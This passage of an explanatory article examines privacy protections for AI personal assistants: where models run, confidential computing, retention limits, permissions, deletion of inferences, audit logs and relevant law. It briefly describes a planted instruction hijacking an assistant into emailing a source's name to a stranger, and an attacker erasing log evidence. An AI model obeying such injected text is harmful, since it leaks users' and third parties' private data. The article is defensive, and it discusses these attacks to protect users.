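The stop button shouldn't turn off her dead man's switch. Otherwise, if she stopped a misbehaving mail agent and had an accident the next day, nothing would raise the alarm. A thief with her phone could also disable the switch by pressing stop. A small separate program should therefore handle the check-ins.

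### Who can read the data where it is processed

Approvals and stop buttons limit what the assistant does, but the company that runs it may still be able to read everything it handles, depending on where the model runs.

| Where the model runs | Who can read the data there | What the protection depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own device | The user, and any person or program with enough access to the device | The device's locks and software |
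| A provider's ordinary cloud | The provider's systems, and staff with access | The provider's rules and internal controls |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Nobody at Apple, by design | Apple's hardware and its published software |
| Muse Confidential VM, as announced | Only the user, according to Meta | The hardware, the software and the user's key |

On-device processing gives the provider the least access to a user's data, but it needs a powerful computer. The Irish Times (2026) described Muse Glimmer, a smaller Meta model that runs locally and needs about 24 to 32 gigabytes of memory. Glimmer can analyse a document without sending it anywhere, but the columnist's laptop couldn't have run the model. The computer also has to stay on for the assistant to run in the background, and the assistant still needs an internet connection to read the news.

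Local storage has its own dangers. Privacy International's *Your future AI Assistant still needs to earn your trust* describes Recall, a Windows feature announced in 2024 that took a screenshot every few seconds. The screenshots stayed on the computer, but the first version kept a searchable database of almost everything the user had seen, including messages they had since deleted. After strong criticism, Microsoft made Recall optional and encrypted the database. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont examined Recall again in April 2025 and found that, after the initial setup, a PIN was enough to open it. Recall still captured disappearing messages, and its filter for sensitive data was unreliable. A partner who knows the PIN could read everything it had saved.

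A company can also withdraw the option to keep data on a device. Amazon removed the setting that stopped Echo speakers from sending data to its servers, because its new AI features relied on its cloud.

In an ordinary cloud, encryption protects the data on its way to the server, but the server must decrypt it before the model can process it. Muse launched with this setup. Opting out of training limits what the provider may do with the data, but the provider is still technically able to read it.

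### Computers that their operators can't look into

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for an iPhone. The phone encrypts each request so that only a server running software Apple has published for inspection can decrypt it. By design, the server deletes the data after it replies, and Apple's staff cannot see the data while the server is processing it.

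Meta already uses a similar method for some AI features in WhatsApp, such as summarising messages. Meta (2025) and *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat* describe the main steps:

1. Before it sends anything, the phone asks the server for cryptographic proof of the software it is running. This is called remote attestation. The phone compares the proof with a public record kept by a third party.
2. If they match, the phone encrypts the request with a temporary key that Meta can't access.
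3. The model handles the request in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts. The surrounding system and Meta's administrators can't inspect it.

In September, Meta promised to introduce Muse Confidential VM "later this year", and Axios reported that it was aiming for a release before the end of 2026. The system would encrypt the whole virtual machine, including conversations, with a key that only the user holds. This is harder to provide for a personal assistant than for a single summary, because an assistant that works while its owner sleeps needs readable data in the machine's memory. The protection therefore still depends on the hardware and on the software inside the machine.

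For Lena, the main benefit would be protection from Meta's own staff and from legal demands. If Meta couldn't read her notes, it couldn't hand over a readable copy. But her mail provider would still have the original emails, and the airline would still have her booking.

None of these four arrangements stops a hijacked assistant from sending data out, because the assistant works with decrypted data. If a planted instruction gets it to email the name of a source to a stranger, the processor decrypts the name as it would for a legitimate task. The NebuSec researchers attacked Muse with code already running inside the user's machine, so encrypting the machine's memory to protect it from Meta would not by itself have kept them out.

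### Keeping less for less time

Data that the assistant no longer has can't leak, wherever the model runs. *When your AI knows you better than anyone*, an opinion article on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes strong encryption and standard retention periods, such as deleting conversations automatically after three months. With that limit, a thief who broke into the account of someone who had used an assistant for two years would find only about an eighth of their conversations.

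A deadline for conversations does little if the assistant's notes on them last forever, so the notes need expiry dates too.

The strictest data rule is zero data retention, under which a provider discards data as soon as it has processed it. Willing (2026), in *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data*, reports that OpenAI was previewing a way to offer this to businesses while still monitoring for risky activity. These aims conflict because a provider that keeps nothing can't search old traffic for an attack it discovers later. A personal assistant also can't discard everything, because it has to remember its user from one day to the next.

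### Permission to read and permission to act

AI products increasingly have different approval rules for reading data and taking actions. For apps connected to ChatGPT, OpenAI offers one setting that makes ChatGPT always ask for approval and another that lets it read without asking. OpenAI's workplace agents need human approval by default for actions that change something, according to its *Workspace agents security overview*, though the person who builds the agent can change this.

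The ChatGPT settings don't change what the connected service allows. If Lena gave ChatGPT a login that can both read and send mail, a stricter setting makes ChatGPT ask before it sends, but the login can still do both. A read-only login from the mail service would be safer, because it would block sending even if ChatGPT's approval check failed.

Privacy International wants an assistant's access to be minimal and momentary, and opposes screens that let users accept every permission at once. It also wants assistants to scrutinize who is making a request and whether the request is unusual, such as one to collect and send three weeks of messages and financial transactions. In Lena's case, ordinary software could enforce part of this by limiting how many emails the assistant can retrieve in one run, but that wouldn't stop an attacker who wanted only a single name.

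### Deleting conclusions as well as records

Suppose Lena deletes the calendar entry for her hospital scan. Her assistant may still have a note that she could be seriously ill, and may repeat it in a later summary. Privacy International asks whether an assistant keeps information after a user withdraws its access, and calls for users to have control over inferred data as well as data they provided.

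Users can tell Muse to "forget" specific things it has learned. As with a false note, this works fully only if the assistant recorded what it derived from each entry. It also can't take back a copy it has already sent to another service.

Users in Xu and colleagues' focus groups wanted a kill switch that would carry out deletion requests quickly and easily. A button that erases everything is easier to build correctly than one that erases a single subject, because it doesn't have to identify which data relate to that subject. But erasing everything would also erase the evidence of an attack, so Lena should save the log first if she suspects one.

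Other people's data is even harder to protect. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* asks what happens to the data of a user's family or employer when an agent reads the user's mail. Lena's sister can't use the kill switch on Lena's assistant, even though its memory also contains her sister's messages.

### Logs that need protection themselves

Meta gives Muse users a complete audit trail of what the agent has done and what it plans to do. The list of plans may be more useful, because Lena can still stop an email that hasn't been sent. Privacy International wants detailed logs and regular checks by outside auditors, so that users don't have to rely on a company's own claims about its privacy controls. The focus groups also asked for regular reports on what information the assistant had shared, with whom and why.

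A log detailed enough to answer all these questions may contain Lena's searches, her contacts and the reasons for each action, which makes it almost as valuable to a thief as her mailbox. Recall shows how much a record can expose even when it never leaves the computer.

The log could record the time, tool, recipient and kind of data instead of copying the message. An entry such as "sent location to sister, 21:40" is usually enough to reveal a mistake. Full details could stay in an encrypted file for 30 days, and the short entries could be kept for a year. The assistant should be able to add entries but not change or delete them. Otherwise, an attacker who controls it could erase evidence of the attack.

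Even short log entries can endanger someone. If Lena's log lists every message to a confidential source, a border officer who unlocks her phone can identify the source without reading the messages. She might do better not to give the assistant any access to that correspondence.

### What the law can require

Many of these proposals would need legal force to bind a company that disagrees. *When your AI knows you better than anyone* recommends that policymakers require providers to disclose who can read stored conversations and under what conditions. Providers would also publish how often their staff open individual conversations and how many outside requests they comply with. The article suggests exploring legal protection for these conversations, similar to the protection for medical records and talks with a lawyer.

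It also raises the question of who may read an assistant's history when its user is incapacitated or dead, which matters to anyone with a dead man's switch. The answer currently depends on the provider's terms and local law, and strong encryption may keep relatives out even if both allow access. If Lena went missing and only she held the key, her sister could be unable to find her last hotel. The article advises people to state in their estate documents who should have access and how to get the passwords. For an emergency, Lena would have to give her sister access to a few chosen details beforehand.

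Existing law affects these products even where it wasn't written for them. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances. According to Ortiz, dots reached individual subscribers in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland late because regulatory approvals took extra time.

Enforcement often comes after the harm. Techlicious recounts that Facebook, now Meta, settled with the US Federal Trade Commission in 2011 over charges that it had repeatedly shared information people believed was private. The commission fined the company $5 billion in 2019 for violating that settlement, and in 2023 accused it of violating the privacy order again. None of these cases concerned Muse, but they are a reason to prefer a system that prevents Meta from reading user data over one that relies on Meta's promise not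 to.
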